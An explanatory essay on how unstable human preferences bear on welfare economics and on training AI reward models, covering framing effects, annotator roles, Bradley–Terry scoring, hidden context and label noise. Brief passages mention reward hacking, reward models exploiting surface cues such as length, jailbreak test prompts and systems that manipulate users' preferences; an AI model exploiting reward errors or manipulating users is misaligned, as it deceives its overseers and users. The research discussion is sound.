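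Charity about desires is also riskier than charity about beliefs. An interpreter who assumes that Karl is right about the rain can check by looking out of the window, but has no similar check on whether Karl should like odd poems. Lewis's preferred method doesn't use Karl's statements to avoid this difficulty, because the interpreter works out Karl's beliefs and desires from his behaviour and history before working out what his words mean. Lewis also expected Karl's beliefs to show in what he says, but found it hard to state a matching principle for desires. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) adds that he had posed the problem in "an unduly individualistic way", since Karl is one of many members of his kind. This suggests that an interpreter could learn how Karl is likely to go wrong by studying other people, as long as they aren't all wrong in the same way.

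These principles still allow more than one interpretation. The encyclopedia's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes a view on which no amount of evidence could single out one correct account of what someone means and believes. This matters little for predicting what people will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends treating people as rational agents because it helps with such predictions, and two interpretations that lead to the same predictions work equally well. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* contrasts this with attributing preferences to people in order to satisfy them, for which the choice of interpretation can matter a great deal. The student who chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot had understandable reasons for both answers. Charity helps an interpreter see those reasons, but it doesn't show which bet to give the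 student.

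## Which choices should count when a person's choices conflict?

Economists have the same difficulty judging whether a policy makes people better off. They have traditionally looked at what people choose, but this works only if those choices agree. In a 1990 experiment, Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked what they would sell it for. Other students chose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups would go home with either a mug or cash, but the typical seller valued the mug at $7.12 and the typical chooser at $3.12. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, point out that the gap looks irrational but doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. Behavioural welfare economics tries to work out what is good for people whose choices conflict in this way.

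### Keeping only the comparisons that never reverse

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose following a person's choices where they are consistent and leaving the ranking undecided where they conflict. They rank x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame. They think choices should guide a policymaker because they are the person's own, not because they are clues to a hidden aim.

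Suppose someone makes these choices in two frames:

| Options | Choice in frame 1 | Choice in frame 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | A |
| A or C | A | A |
| B or C | B | C |
| A, B or C | A | A |

A ranks above both B and C, but B and C are not ranked against each other. If A is unavailable, the rule doesn't count choosing either B or C as a mistake.

Two options can be unranked without being tied. If one person values the mug at $3.12 in one frame and $7.12 in the other, the mug is better than $3 and worse than $8, but unranked against both $5 and $6. It can't be tied with both, because $6 is better than $5. A reward model can't represent an unranked pair, because any two scores are either equal or one is higher.

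The rule never produces a loop if the observer knows what the person would choose from every set of options. If the rule ranked A above B, B above C and C above A, the person could not choose any of them when all three were available, but people do choose something. Bernheim and Rangel describe someone who picks A over B, B over C and C over A, but picks A when all three are available. The choice from all three leaves A and C unranked, which breaks the loop. An annotator who judges only pairs never chooses from all three, so the rule can still produce a loop from annotation data.

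Bernheim and Rangel prove that any rule that ranks more options than theirs must overrule some of the person's choices. In the table, for instance, ranking B above C would mean treating the person's choice of C in frame 2 as a mistake. Because their rule never overrules a choice, it may leave few options ranked. Considering another frame can remove a ranking but never add one.

Random variation causes the same problem if each occasion counts as a separate frame. Someone who gives their usual answer to a question about kidneys 86% of the time has only about a 5% chance of giving it on all of 20 occasions. A developer could instead take each person's majority choice within each frame, then look for reversals between frames. Bernheim and Rangel are wary of using majority choice across frames too. Anyone can invent more variations of a frame, so there is no natural way to count them, and people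 may understand their options best in a frame they rarely meet.

### Leaving out choices made in error

Bernheim and Rangel let a policymaker ignore a choice if the person misunderstood the options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. This doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car. A simple test of what someone noticed may be enough to reveal such a mistake. Similarly, a developer could discard an annotator's high score for a reply that only repeated the prompt, without asking the annotator to explain the score.

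A person's choices can conflict even when they understood the options both times. Suppose someone orders fruit for next week's lunch, but picks cake when lunch arrives. Some economists would trust the order, because the person made it free from temptation. Others would trust the later choice, because people appreciate a reward best when it is in front of them. Asking the person in advance which choice should count doesn't settle the matter, because trusting their answer already assumes that judgments made in advance are the better guide.

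### Working back from a model of the distortion

Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, think Bernheim and Rangel's rule leaves too much unranked. They assume a person has one underlying ranking, which irrelevant details distort. They propose a model of the distortion and work out which underlying rankings could have produced all the observed choices.

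In one of their examples, a person looks through options in alphabetical order. On Mondays the person's choices fit the ranking c, a, b, and on Fridays they fit a, c, b. Bernheim and Rangel would leave a and c unranked. But suppose the person takes the first option that is good enough or, if none is, the best one available. On Mondays the person passes over a and takes c, so a isn't good enough and c must be better. On Fridays the person's standards are lower, so a is good enough too and gets chosen because it comes first. The underlying ranking is therefore c, a, b.

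Choices can also rule out a model. If the person took the last option instead of the best one whenever none was good enough, they would pick b over a on Mondays, which they don't do.

The choice of model can overturn a comparison on which all the observed rankings agree. Suppose someone ranks four options c, b, a, d on one occasion and d, b, a, c on another. Both rankings put b above a. Now assume that anyone who reverses two options also reverses everything between them in the underlying ranking. The underlying ranking can't be c, b, a, d, because the second report would then reverse c and d but leave b above a. It could be c, a, b, d, in which case the first report swaps only a and b, and the second reverses the whole ranking. The only other possibility is d, a, b, c. Under this assumption, the person prefers a to b.

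The data can rule out some models of error, but several may still fit the data and lead to different recommendations. The theorem about planners and rewards implies the same about inferring values from behaviour.

### People whom the frame doesn't sway

Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, assume less about how people go wrong. They imagine an internet company that asks customers to share their data and randomly assigns each customer to one of two policies. Of the customers who have to opt in, 40% share their data, compared with 65% of those who have to opt out.

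If a default never makes anyone choose the opposite, people who opt in would also share if sharing were the default. So 40% would share under either policy, the 35% who opt out would refuse under either, and the other 25% follow the default. Goldin and Reck assume that consistent choices reveal preferences. Under that assumption, 53% of the consistent customers (40 out of 75) prefer to share.

The choices don't show what the other 25% want, so anywhere from 40% to 65% of all customers could prefer to share. If some people always go against the default, the range widens to between 5% and 100%. A researcher can narrow the range by assuming that people who are swayed by the default want the same as similar people who aren't. But the two groups may differ. In data on company pensions, Goldin and Reck found that sensitivity to the default was strongly linked to a preference for enrolling.

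Developers could apply the same calculation to the order in which annotators see two responses. They would need to randomize the order, but each annotator could judge each pair just once. However, as Goldin and Reck acknowledge, the method can't detect a mistake that people make in every frame, such as assuming that a longer response is more informative.

### Is there a rational chooser inside?

Another approach is to ask what people would choose if they were informed and made no errors. Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein consider a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever food is at the front. The director has to put something there, so Thaler and Sunstein recommend the arrangement that makes customers better off by their own judgement. They take that judgement to be what customers would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect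 self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls the general approach preference purification. He supports it as a way of measuring welfare but has doubts about steering people's choices.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. A household that pays more than it needs to for the same electricity would rather pay less. But cake and fruit have no such objective ranking. They imagine Joe, who takes whichever is at the front, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but none of his limitations. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. Even this knowledge may not determine which is better for him overall. If it doesn't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is at the front, as Joe does.

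Some critics of preference purification conclude that it assumes an inner rational agent with complete preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that causes errors. Some economists might identify this agent with slow, deliberate thinking, but there is no obvious reason to expect such thinking to produce complete preferences on its own, because it evolved later than automatic thinking and may mainly support it.

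In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) divides the critique of purified preferences into three claims and questions each one: these preferences have no psychological basis, there is little evidence of what they are, and policies should help people choose rather than try to satisfy them. In their reply, *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante and colleagues argue that Hausman's defence still relies on an inner rational agent.

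In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2023) defends purification without such an agent. Beck distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. An economist can look for coherent preferences that fit a person's attitudes without claiming that a perfect reasoner already holds them.

In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) also treats purified preferences as ones that people ought to have, given their desires and commitments, but thinks purification can still fail. Suppose you are choosing between a small, tasteful flat near work and a large, tacky one near nature. You care about all these things but have no settled view of how much each matters. Even if rationality requires you to rank the flats, it may not require a particular ranking. Until you decide, there may be no fact about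 which flat is better for you. The fallacy is to infer that your welfare is already precise because you ought to have precise preferences.

This objection is harder to answer than the one about the inner agent, because it applies even if purification describes rationality correctly. Thoma notes that Bernheim and Rangel avoid the fallacy because their rule can leave options unranked.

### Valuing opportunity

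In 2004, Sugden proposed judging policies by the opportunities they give people, instead of by how well they satisfy people's preferences. More options are valuable because they let people act on whatever preferences they turn out to have. On this view, the cafeteria should offer both cake and fruit. Joe doesn't need stable preferences or reasons for his choices, and nobody needs to work out which one he really wants.

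But the cafeteria still has to put something at the front. More options can also stop people from choosing at all. Bernheim and Rangel describe someone who takes strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, whichever it is, but takes nothing when there are 30. It's hard to see how the extra flavours benefit this person. A chatbot could let users choose between a short and a long answer, which would respect people who want different things on different days. But it can't offer every possible answer, and developers still have to decide which one to show first.

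### A pattern of choice or a state of mind?

These disagreements partly depend on what a preference is. Hausman's *Subjective total comparative evaluations* defends the view that it is a mental state in which a person judges how options compare, taking everything relevant into account. Hausman has used the example of Romeo, who kills himself because he wrongly believes that Juliet is dead. His choice doesn't show that he prefers death to a life with Juliet. An observer has to know what Romeo believes before inferring what he prefers.

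In 2016, Franz Dietrich and Christian List also defended the mental view by comparing preferences to electrons. Physicists accept that electrons exist because their best theories need them, although nobody can see one. Dietrich and List argue that preferences have the same status in economics.

Thoma defends the rival view that a preference is a pattern in what people choose or would choose. Thoma (2021) accepts that economists must describe the options as the chooser sees them. Romeo, for example, thinks he is choosing between death and life without Juliet, so his choice reveals a preference between those two. Economists need to know something about his mind to describe his options, but his preference can still be a pattern of choice. In *Reply to Hausman*, Thoma (2023) adds that Hausman concedes that the constraints of decision theory are idealisations.

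The two views differ on how to treat people who can't explain their choices. If a preference is a pattern of choice, a reader who always picks the stranger of two poems prefers strange poems, even if the reader can't explain why. A reader who always picks the poem on the left also follows a pattern, but that pattern isn't a preference about poems.

On Hausman's view, a reader who judges one poem better than another may have a preference even if they can't explain it. But a steady pattern of choices isn't enough, because the reader must have compared the poems. An annotator who clicks without weighing up the responses has made a choice without having a preference. Giving a good reason for a choice is some evidence that the person compared the options, although people can invent reasons afterwards.

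When people can't explain their choices, Bernheim and Rangel's method is less affected because it can rank options from choices alone. It requires other evidence only to exclude choices based on a misunderstanding. The lack of explanations matters most when trying to purify preferences, which requires knowing which influences on a choice the person would reject.

### Choosing on someone else's behalf

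The economists' theories are about what is good for the person choosing, but annotators mostly choose for others. Even a stable preference for long answers wouldn't show that long answers are good for users.

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that the target for AI systems should be norms suited to their role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than preferences. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these norms. The paper rejects the idea that a system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible, and that a system serving many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

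People already judge each other by how well they perform their roles. A tutor who gives a student a finished essay is doing the job badly, even if the student asked for it and really prefers it. If a chatbot acts as a tutor, developers should ask annotators which response a good tutor would give, instead of which one they like.

Norms may also help when a system influences what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences while interacting with AI systems. A developer who measures only whether users get what they want can't distinguish a system that respects users from one that has changed what they want. A developer who also applies a norm against manipulation could make that distinction.

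But annotators still have to judge whether a particular response meets a norm, and those judgements can be unstable too. People in the kidney studies changed their answers even though they were deciding who ought to receive a transplant, not what they would enjoy. An agreed norm helps by giving people something to check a doubtful judgement against.

### Three jobs for an annotator

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers rarely make clear why annotators' judgements should count. Annotators may be extending the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may be giving evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority to decide how a system behaves, because they represent the public.

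The InstructGPT researchers took the first approach. They wrote that they were aligning the system to their own preferences, and they preferred applicants who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Researchers at Anthropic instead let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves in 2022, which Coyne classes as using them for evidence. Each role calls for different annotators and different checks:

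| Annotators' role | Whom to recruit | Suitable checks |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People likely to judge as the designers would | Agreement with the designers or with each other |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement with each other |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Neither kind of agreement |
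| Authority | A random, representative sample | Neither kind of agreement |

None of these checks shows whether annotators would repeat their own judgements. The role determines how much that matters and whether developers need annotators' reasons.

If annotators extend the designers' judgement, a changed answer is a simple error, and the designers can correct it by looking at the responses themselves, without knowing the annotator's reasons. Annotators need to know the designers' reasons to apply them to new cases. Instability becomes a serious problem only if the designers change their minds too, because then the annotators have no fixed judgement to copy.

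If annotators' choices are used as evidence about facts, an annotator who changes their answer is unreliable. Asking more annotators can help. If five annotators are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time. But if a long answer looks more accurate to all of them, they will tend to make the same mistake. Reasons are especially useful here because they can show what an annotator knows. A choice explained by "I'm a nurse, and that dose is too high" deserves more weight than one given without a reason.

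When developers want to know what a community thinks, a person who wavers may accurately reflect an undecided community, so developers shouldn't discard such answers as noise. If the share of people who find a joke offensive changes with the wording of the question, though, the community may have no settled view to measure. Developers can count how many people are offended without asking why, but asking can reveal that some people misunderstood the joke.

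Authority depends on who makes a decision, so annotators don't have to justify their answers, just as voters don't have to explain their votes. A vote is also valid even if the voter might change their mind next year. But if the order of the responses determines the result, whoever arranged them has made the decision, and the developer could then claim that the public had decided. Coyne warns about a related problem, in which developers appear to hand over responsibility while keeping most of the control.

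Unclear instructions can make annotators look inconsistent under any of these models. Coyne points out that the InstructGPT contractors, who had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", might not have known whether to apply company policy, their own views or the community's standards.

Coyne recommends separating the qualities that annotators judge and choosing one of three models for each. Designers can decide a chatbot's tone, because it is their product. Knowledgeable annotators can provide evidence on whether a medicine's dose is correct, and a community can show whether it finds certain song lyrics offensive. A representative group should have authority over whether a chatbot takes a position on a disputed election. When these qualities conflict, someone still has to decide how much each should count. Coyne replies that developers can apply the same three models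 to that decision.

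## What does a reward model learn from unstable choices?

Whichever job developers give annotators, they usually turn the resulting choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. Under this model, people sometimes contradict themselves, and they do so more often when two scores are close. An annotator who judges the same pair of responses twice should give different answers half the time if the scores are equal, 43% of the time if they differ by 0.8, 21% if they differ by 2, and only about 4% if they differ by 4. The kidney studies fit this pattern, since people changed their answers most often when the choice was close.

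Contradictory choices can also help a reward model learn how strong a preference is. If annotators always picked A over B, their choices would show that A should score higher, but not by how much. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that how often people choose each option reflects the strength of their preference, with larger differences in value pushing the probabilities closer to 0 or 1. Bradley–Terry training therefore treats wavering as a sign of a weak preference, though whether that is right depends on why people waver.

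### Errors that average out

Suppose annotators click the wrong button in 20% of comparisons, whatever the responses are. If they mean to pick A over B 69% of the time, they actually pick A 61% of the time, and the gap between the reward model's scores for A and B falls from 0.8 to 0.46. A gap of 4 would fall to 1.3. The gaps all shrink, but A still scores higher as long as annotators misclick less than half the time. In the 69% example, the developer needs about three times as many comparisons to be equally sure that A is ahead.

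With enough labels, training can cope with a lot of this noise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a simulation in which random Bradley–Terry variation changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The scaling trend found with clean labels still held, though slightly less tightly. The researchers suspect that noisy data need more comparisons before the trend becomes clear.

The number of labels a developer needs depends on which comparisons they collect. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the size of the gaps between scores matters, as does how well the comparisons connect the responses that the model will later rank. They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them on general requests from one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback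 put 82% of pairs in the right order, compared with 74–75% for two models trained on datasets that emphasised safety. Those two datasets had larger score gaps than the third outside dataset, SHP, but SHP's comparisons were better connected to the test, and its model reached 78%. Another reward model determined the right order, so the test measured agreement with that model.

More data can't make a reward model's predictions accurate if no set of scores fits the choices. In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues altered the choice probabilities so that they no longer followed the Bradley–Terry model, without changing the best-fitting scores. After 131,072 comparisons, the trained model came close to those scores, but its predicted probabilities were still off by an average of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for unaltered data.

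Developers can also try to identify which annotators make the most errors. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) proposes a method for comparisons that several people have judged. The method alternates between estimating the true preference in each comparison and estimating how reliably each annotator identifies it. This makes sense if there is one true preference, but when people want different things, an annotator who consistently holds a minority view could look unreliable.

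### Errors that don't

Suppose annotators pick a padded answer over an equally informative short one 60% of the time. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on these choices scores the padded answer about 0.41 higher, and collecting ten times as many labels only makes that estimate more precise.

Order is easier to deal with, because a developer can shuffle the options. In PRISM-X, participants ranked the last of four chatbots on the screen best in 28.6% of trials, instead of the 25% expected by chance. Kirk and colleagues had randomised the positions, so this favoured no chatbot, but it would have raised the score of one that always came last. Wording is harder to balance, because all the annotators on a project normally read the same instructions. A developer could vary the instructions, but would then have to decide how to combine answers to different questions.

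A reward model can learn a misleading cue without any fault in the training method. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes models that exploit surface features because those features predict which response people chose in the training data. Its remedy is to estimate how giving more weight to each training pair would change the model's errors on a set of test questions, then reweight the pairs and train again. This can reduce the model's reliance on a misleading cue, but developers must first decide that the cue is a mistake.

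### Hidden context

People can also change their answers for good reasons that nobody records. Suppose someone often asks a chatbot about household repairs. About 60% of the time, they are in a hurry and slightly prefer A, a short answer. The other 40% of the time, they are attempting something risky and strongly prefer B, which includes a safety warning.

| | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
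| 60% of occasions | 1 | 0 | A |
| 40% of occasions | 0 | 10 | B |
| Average | 0.6 | 4 | A wins 60% of the time |

B is worth far more on average, but a reward model trained on these choices scores A 0.41 higher than B. It would learn the same scores if B were worth only 1.1 on the risky occasions, even though A would then be better on average. A comparison records which response won but not how much the win mattered. The Bradley–Terry model therefore treats the 60–40 split as a weak preference for A, although the choices behind it include a strong preference for B.

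Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but isn't available to the reward model. It can be the annotator's identity, the day of the week, the criterion the annotator was using, or a passing error of judgement. In their example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and slightly prefer not to read about grants for poorer students. If the developer trains on their choices, the chatbot will mention the grants less, which harms a minority of students far more than it benefits the majority.

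"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves that Bradley–Terry training deals with hidden context by following the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. A response's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the other responses. If the developer has unlimited data, compares every pair equally often and lets the model give each response any score, the reward model ranks responses in the order of their Borda counts.

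*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows why a reward model ranks responses by Borda count. Training raises a response's score if it wins more often than the score predicts and lowers it if it wins less often. When training finishes, each response's predicted average chance of winning equals its actual one, which is its Borda count. A higher score always means a higher predicted chance, so ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

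With two responses, the one that wins more often has the higher Borda count. Adding a third response can reverse this order. Suppose the developer adds a response C, and the person ranks the responses, from best to worst, A, B, C on 60% of occasions and B, C, A on the other 40%.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
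| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now gets the highest score, although the person still picks A over B 60% of the time. That happens to be the better result here, but it came from adding C, which nobody ranks first. A different C could have left A ahead. The scores therefore depend partly on which other responses the developer included.

Annotators can exploit this. If the two rankings belong to different groups of people, the 60% who prefer A could pretend to rank B last. B would then beat C only 40% of the time, its Borda count would fall to 40%, and A would rank first. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count is well known for creating this kind of incentive.

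Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking matches average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, as it might if a tired annotator were equally erratic about all of them. The two differ in the repair example because B's value varies much more than A's. They also prove that no method can always recover average values from comparisons alone, however many the developer collects.

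Average value isn't always the better target, though, because maximising it can let a few people with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else, which the researchers say could be dangerous. The Borda count gives extreme values less weight, so it favours responses that many people find acceptable over ones that a few people love. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests this could be one reason some chatbots feel like "the safe average".

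### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each response a distribution of possible scores instead of a single one. The simpler of their two versions estimates an average m and a spread s for each response, and predicts

P(A over B) = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a value drawn from a standard bell curve is below z. The other version estimates the probability of each of several fixed scores. Training can detect a wide spread because such a response sometimes loses to poor responses and sometimes beats good ones.

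The first test of the new method used artificial data, with options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their own number. Those from 0.8 upwards were equally likely to be worth double their number or nothing, so they had the highest average values. But they would win only about half of their comparisons, and ordinary training scored them by that win rate instead of their average value. The new method gave each of them a wide spread of possible scores, which correctly showed that something hidden affected their value.

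The researchers then used HH-RLHF, the dataset that Wu later used to test annotators. Annotators picked the more helpful response in half of its comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. A reward model trained on both halves receives no label showing which criterion applied. The researchers tested their models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

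| Training labels and method | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agreed with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, distribution of fixed scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, judged by its low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging each response by the bottom of its score range reduced the problem, which learning a distribution did not do by itself. This penalises responses that score well on one criterion and badly on the other. The method also detected that the dataset mixed two criteria. In the version that uses averages and spreads, differences between responses accounted for 77–89% of the variation in scores when the model learned from one half of the data, but only 53% when it learned from both halves.

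These results concern which answers a reward model prefers, not what a chatbot trained on it would do. Judging responses by the low end of their score distributions can penalise an answer that a minority badly needs, because its scores are spread out too. The method also can't recover B's value of 10 in the repair example, because the choices don't contain that information.

Later work has mostly tried to identify the context instead of averaging over it. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, infer a hidden description of each user and let the scores depend on it. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats the preferences of different groups as separate goals and looks for behaviour that can't be improved for one group without making another worse off. *AllotNet*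 (2026), a model of judgements about humanitarian aid, uses recorded information about people to combine several sets of decision weights. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that developers need preferences among three responses, rather than two, when annotators differ in unrecorded ways.

These methods handle lasting differences between people better than changes within one person. A system that can identify who is asking about repairs will still average that person's choices across hurried days and risky days, unless the request shows which kind of day it is.

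### Judging decisions instead of rewards

Choices can also look noisy because the developer has misunderstood what people are judging. The standard model of how people compare clips of an AI system uses only the reward earned. *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* replaces reward with regret, meaning how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If actions have predictable results,

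regret = value of the starting position − (reward during the clip + value of the final position)

where the value of a position is the most reward the agent could still collect from there.

Suppose an agent loses 1 point with each step and starts five steps from its goal, so its starting position is worth −5. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips earn −2, so the standard model predicts that people will choose between them at random. The first clip ends at a position worth −3, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends at a position worth −7, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With a gap of 4, the regret model predicts that people will pick the first clip 98% of the time.

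The researchers tested both models with an online game in which a van has to reach a destination without hitting a sheep. They taught participants what each event was worth in dollars, so the researchers knew the true rewards. Each participant then compared 40–50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who had not understood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model fitted these preferences better, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62 for the standard model and 0.69 for guessing. Its improvement over the standard model is modest, equivalent to giving people's actual choices a probability of about 57% instead of about 54%.

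Another weakness of the standard model is that adding 2 points to every step's reward would not change its predictions for clips of equal length. Each step would then earn a point instead of losing one, so the agent would do best by never reaching the goal. The regret model predicts different choices after this change, so the data can rule it out.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the developer assumes they are judging by reward. The learned score then estimates how much worse each action is than the best one available, and an agent can still use it by taking the action that scores highest. In simulations, this mistaken assumption usually did little harm, but errors in the scores sometimes led agents to end a task too early or to avoid ending it.

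This may help to explain why RLHF works for chatbots. Developers usually train a chatbot as if each reply were a separate task, even though conversations continue. Knox and colleagues argue that this makes sense if annotators judge each reply by how good a move it is in the conversation, because they are then already taking later turns into account. This interpretation changes what the score means but not the training code. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) shows that the starting value in the formula cancels out when two replies answer the same prompt, because both start from the same point.

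The regret model assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which is harder in areas they know little about. People may also switch between judging decisions and judging results. Buying a winning lottery ticket is a poor decision with an excellent result, and the researchers suspect that people can judge such cases either way. An annotator who judged decisions one day and results the next would look inconsistent under both models. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise in which people look beyond the end of a clip but don't necessarily compare it with the best possible behaviour.

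### Allowing loops

Suppose annotators pick A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Every response has a Borda count (average win rate) of 50%, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score and wrongly predicts that each response has a 50% chance of winning any comparison.

Nash learning from human feedback avoids this by training a model to predict directly which of two responses people would choose. The developer then looks for a chatbot whose answers win at least half the time against those of any other chatbot. In the example, that chatbot would give each of the three answers a third of the time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) presents the method as a response to RLHF's difficulties with loops. The method doesn't solve the problem of hidden context. In the repair example, it would still choose A, because A wins 60% of the time.

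The extra flexibility can require more data. Ten responses form 45 pairs, and a method that assumes nothing about how the pairs are related has to learn each one separately. A method based on scores can use all nine comparisons that involve a response to estimate its score. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) uses a similar example to argue that models that allow loops can need more annotations and be more prone to reward hacking, in which a system exploits errors in its reward. The example assumes that a single score for each response fits the true preferences, so it shows the drawbacks of flexibility when it isn't needed.

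Persistent loops seem to be rare in individuals, so the main reason to use these methods is the loops that appear when developers pool different people's choices. Better data may help more than a better formula. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used the plain Bradley–Terry model with 26 million carefully selected pairs, and its largest Llama-based version beat all existing open reward models on seven benchmarks. It also compared several published reward models built on the same 27-billion-parameter base, and those with altered formulas did worse on average than the original. But benchmarks with one correct answer per question can't show whether a model treats people fairly when they disagree.

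### Flipping labels on purpose

To measure how much damage wrong labels do, Wu reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels on 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF, then trained two reward models on the resulting data, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. The flips were artificial, not observed in annotators.

Wu measured the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses in a separate set of test pairs. The margin halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one. The smaller model's accuracy on the test pairs barely changed at first.

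| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs on which the model changed its preference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% |

In the first row, about 6% of test pairs went from right to wrong and about 5% went from wrong to right. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall accuracy doesn't show how many pairs changed.

A reward model's margins should shrink when it learns correctly from labels that include random flips. In the Bradley–Terry model, randomly flipping 25% of labels halves a small gap between two responses' scores, and flipping about 10% halves a gap of 4, without changing which response is ahead. Wu treats the shrinking margin as a sign of trouble that accuracy doesn't reveal, but it doesn't by itself show that the model ranks responses worse. A smaller margin does matter when the chatbot is trained,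 because the penalty for drifting from the original chatbot then carries more weight.

Wu also used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 chatbot answers, and judged the choices with the model trained on unflipped labels. When half the labels were flipped, the selected answers were no better than random ones. That model's scores still rose as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen an improvement.

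When labels were flipped half the time, the smaller model tended to rank longer answers higher, with a correlation of 0.39 between its ranking and a ranking by length. Such labels can't favour long answers on average, so this tendency probably came from the model or its training. A reward model may therefore favour long answers even when annotators have no such preference.

Reversing the labels on the closest pairs did far more harm than reversing them on the clearest pairs. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the smaller model changed its preference on 40% of test pairs, almost as many as when half of all labels were wrong. Reversing the 30% with the largest margins changed its preference on 23%. This is worrying because people are least consistent in close calls. But Wu reversed all of these labels, whereas annotators with no preference would reverse only about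 half. Only annotators with a shared bias would reverse nearly all of them.

Nobody knows how close real data come to these levels. Wu estimates that 10–15% of HH-RLHF labels were already wrong, because researchers and annotators agreed on only 63% of them. That estimate looks low. If every comparison had a right answer and both sides made independent mistakes equally often, 63% agreement would mean that each was wrong about a quarter of the time. But some of the disagreement surely reflects differences in taste, which random label flips model poorly.

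### PRISM participants two years later

PRISM-X tested what a chatbot gains from learning one person's choices. Kirk and colleagues trained two copies of one of Meta's openly available Llama models on the pooled choices that PRISM participants had made in 2023. For the second copy, training also produced a short code for each participant, which adjusted the chatbot to that person. They trained both copies with direct preference optimisation, which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the chatbot itself without a separate reward model.

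In 2025, the 530 returning participants talked to both chatbots, the original Llama and a version that received a written description of them. They didn't know which was which.

| Chatbot | Favourite first response | Rating of the conversation compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on pooled choices and adjusted to the person | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled choices | 28.5% | +4.3 |
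| Original Llama | 22.0% | – |
| Given a description of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Training on people's choices clearly helped, but most of the benefit came from the pooled data. Adjusting the chatbot to the individual added about 1.5 points to ratings on a 0-to-100 scale. That difference was statistically significant, but the difference in participants' final rankings was not.

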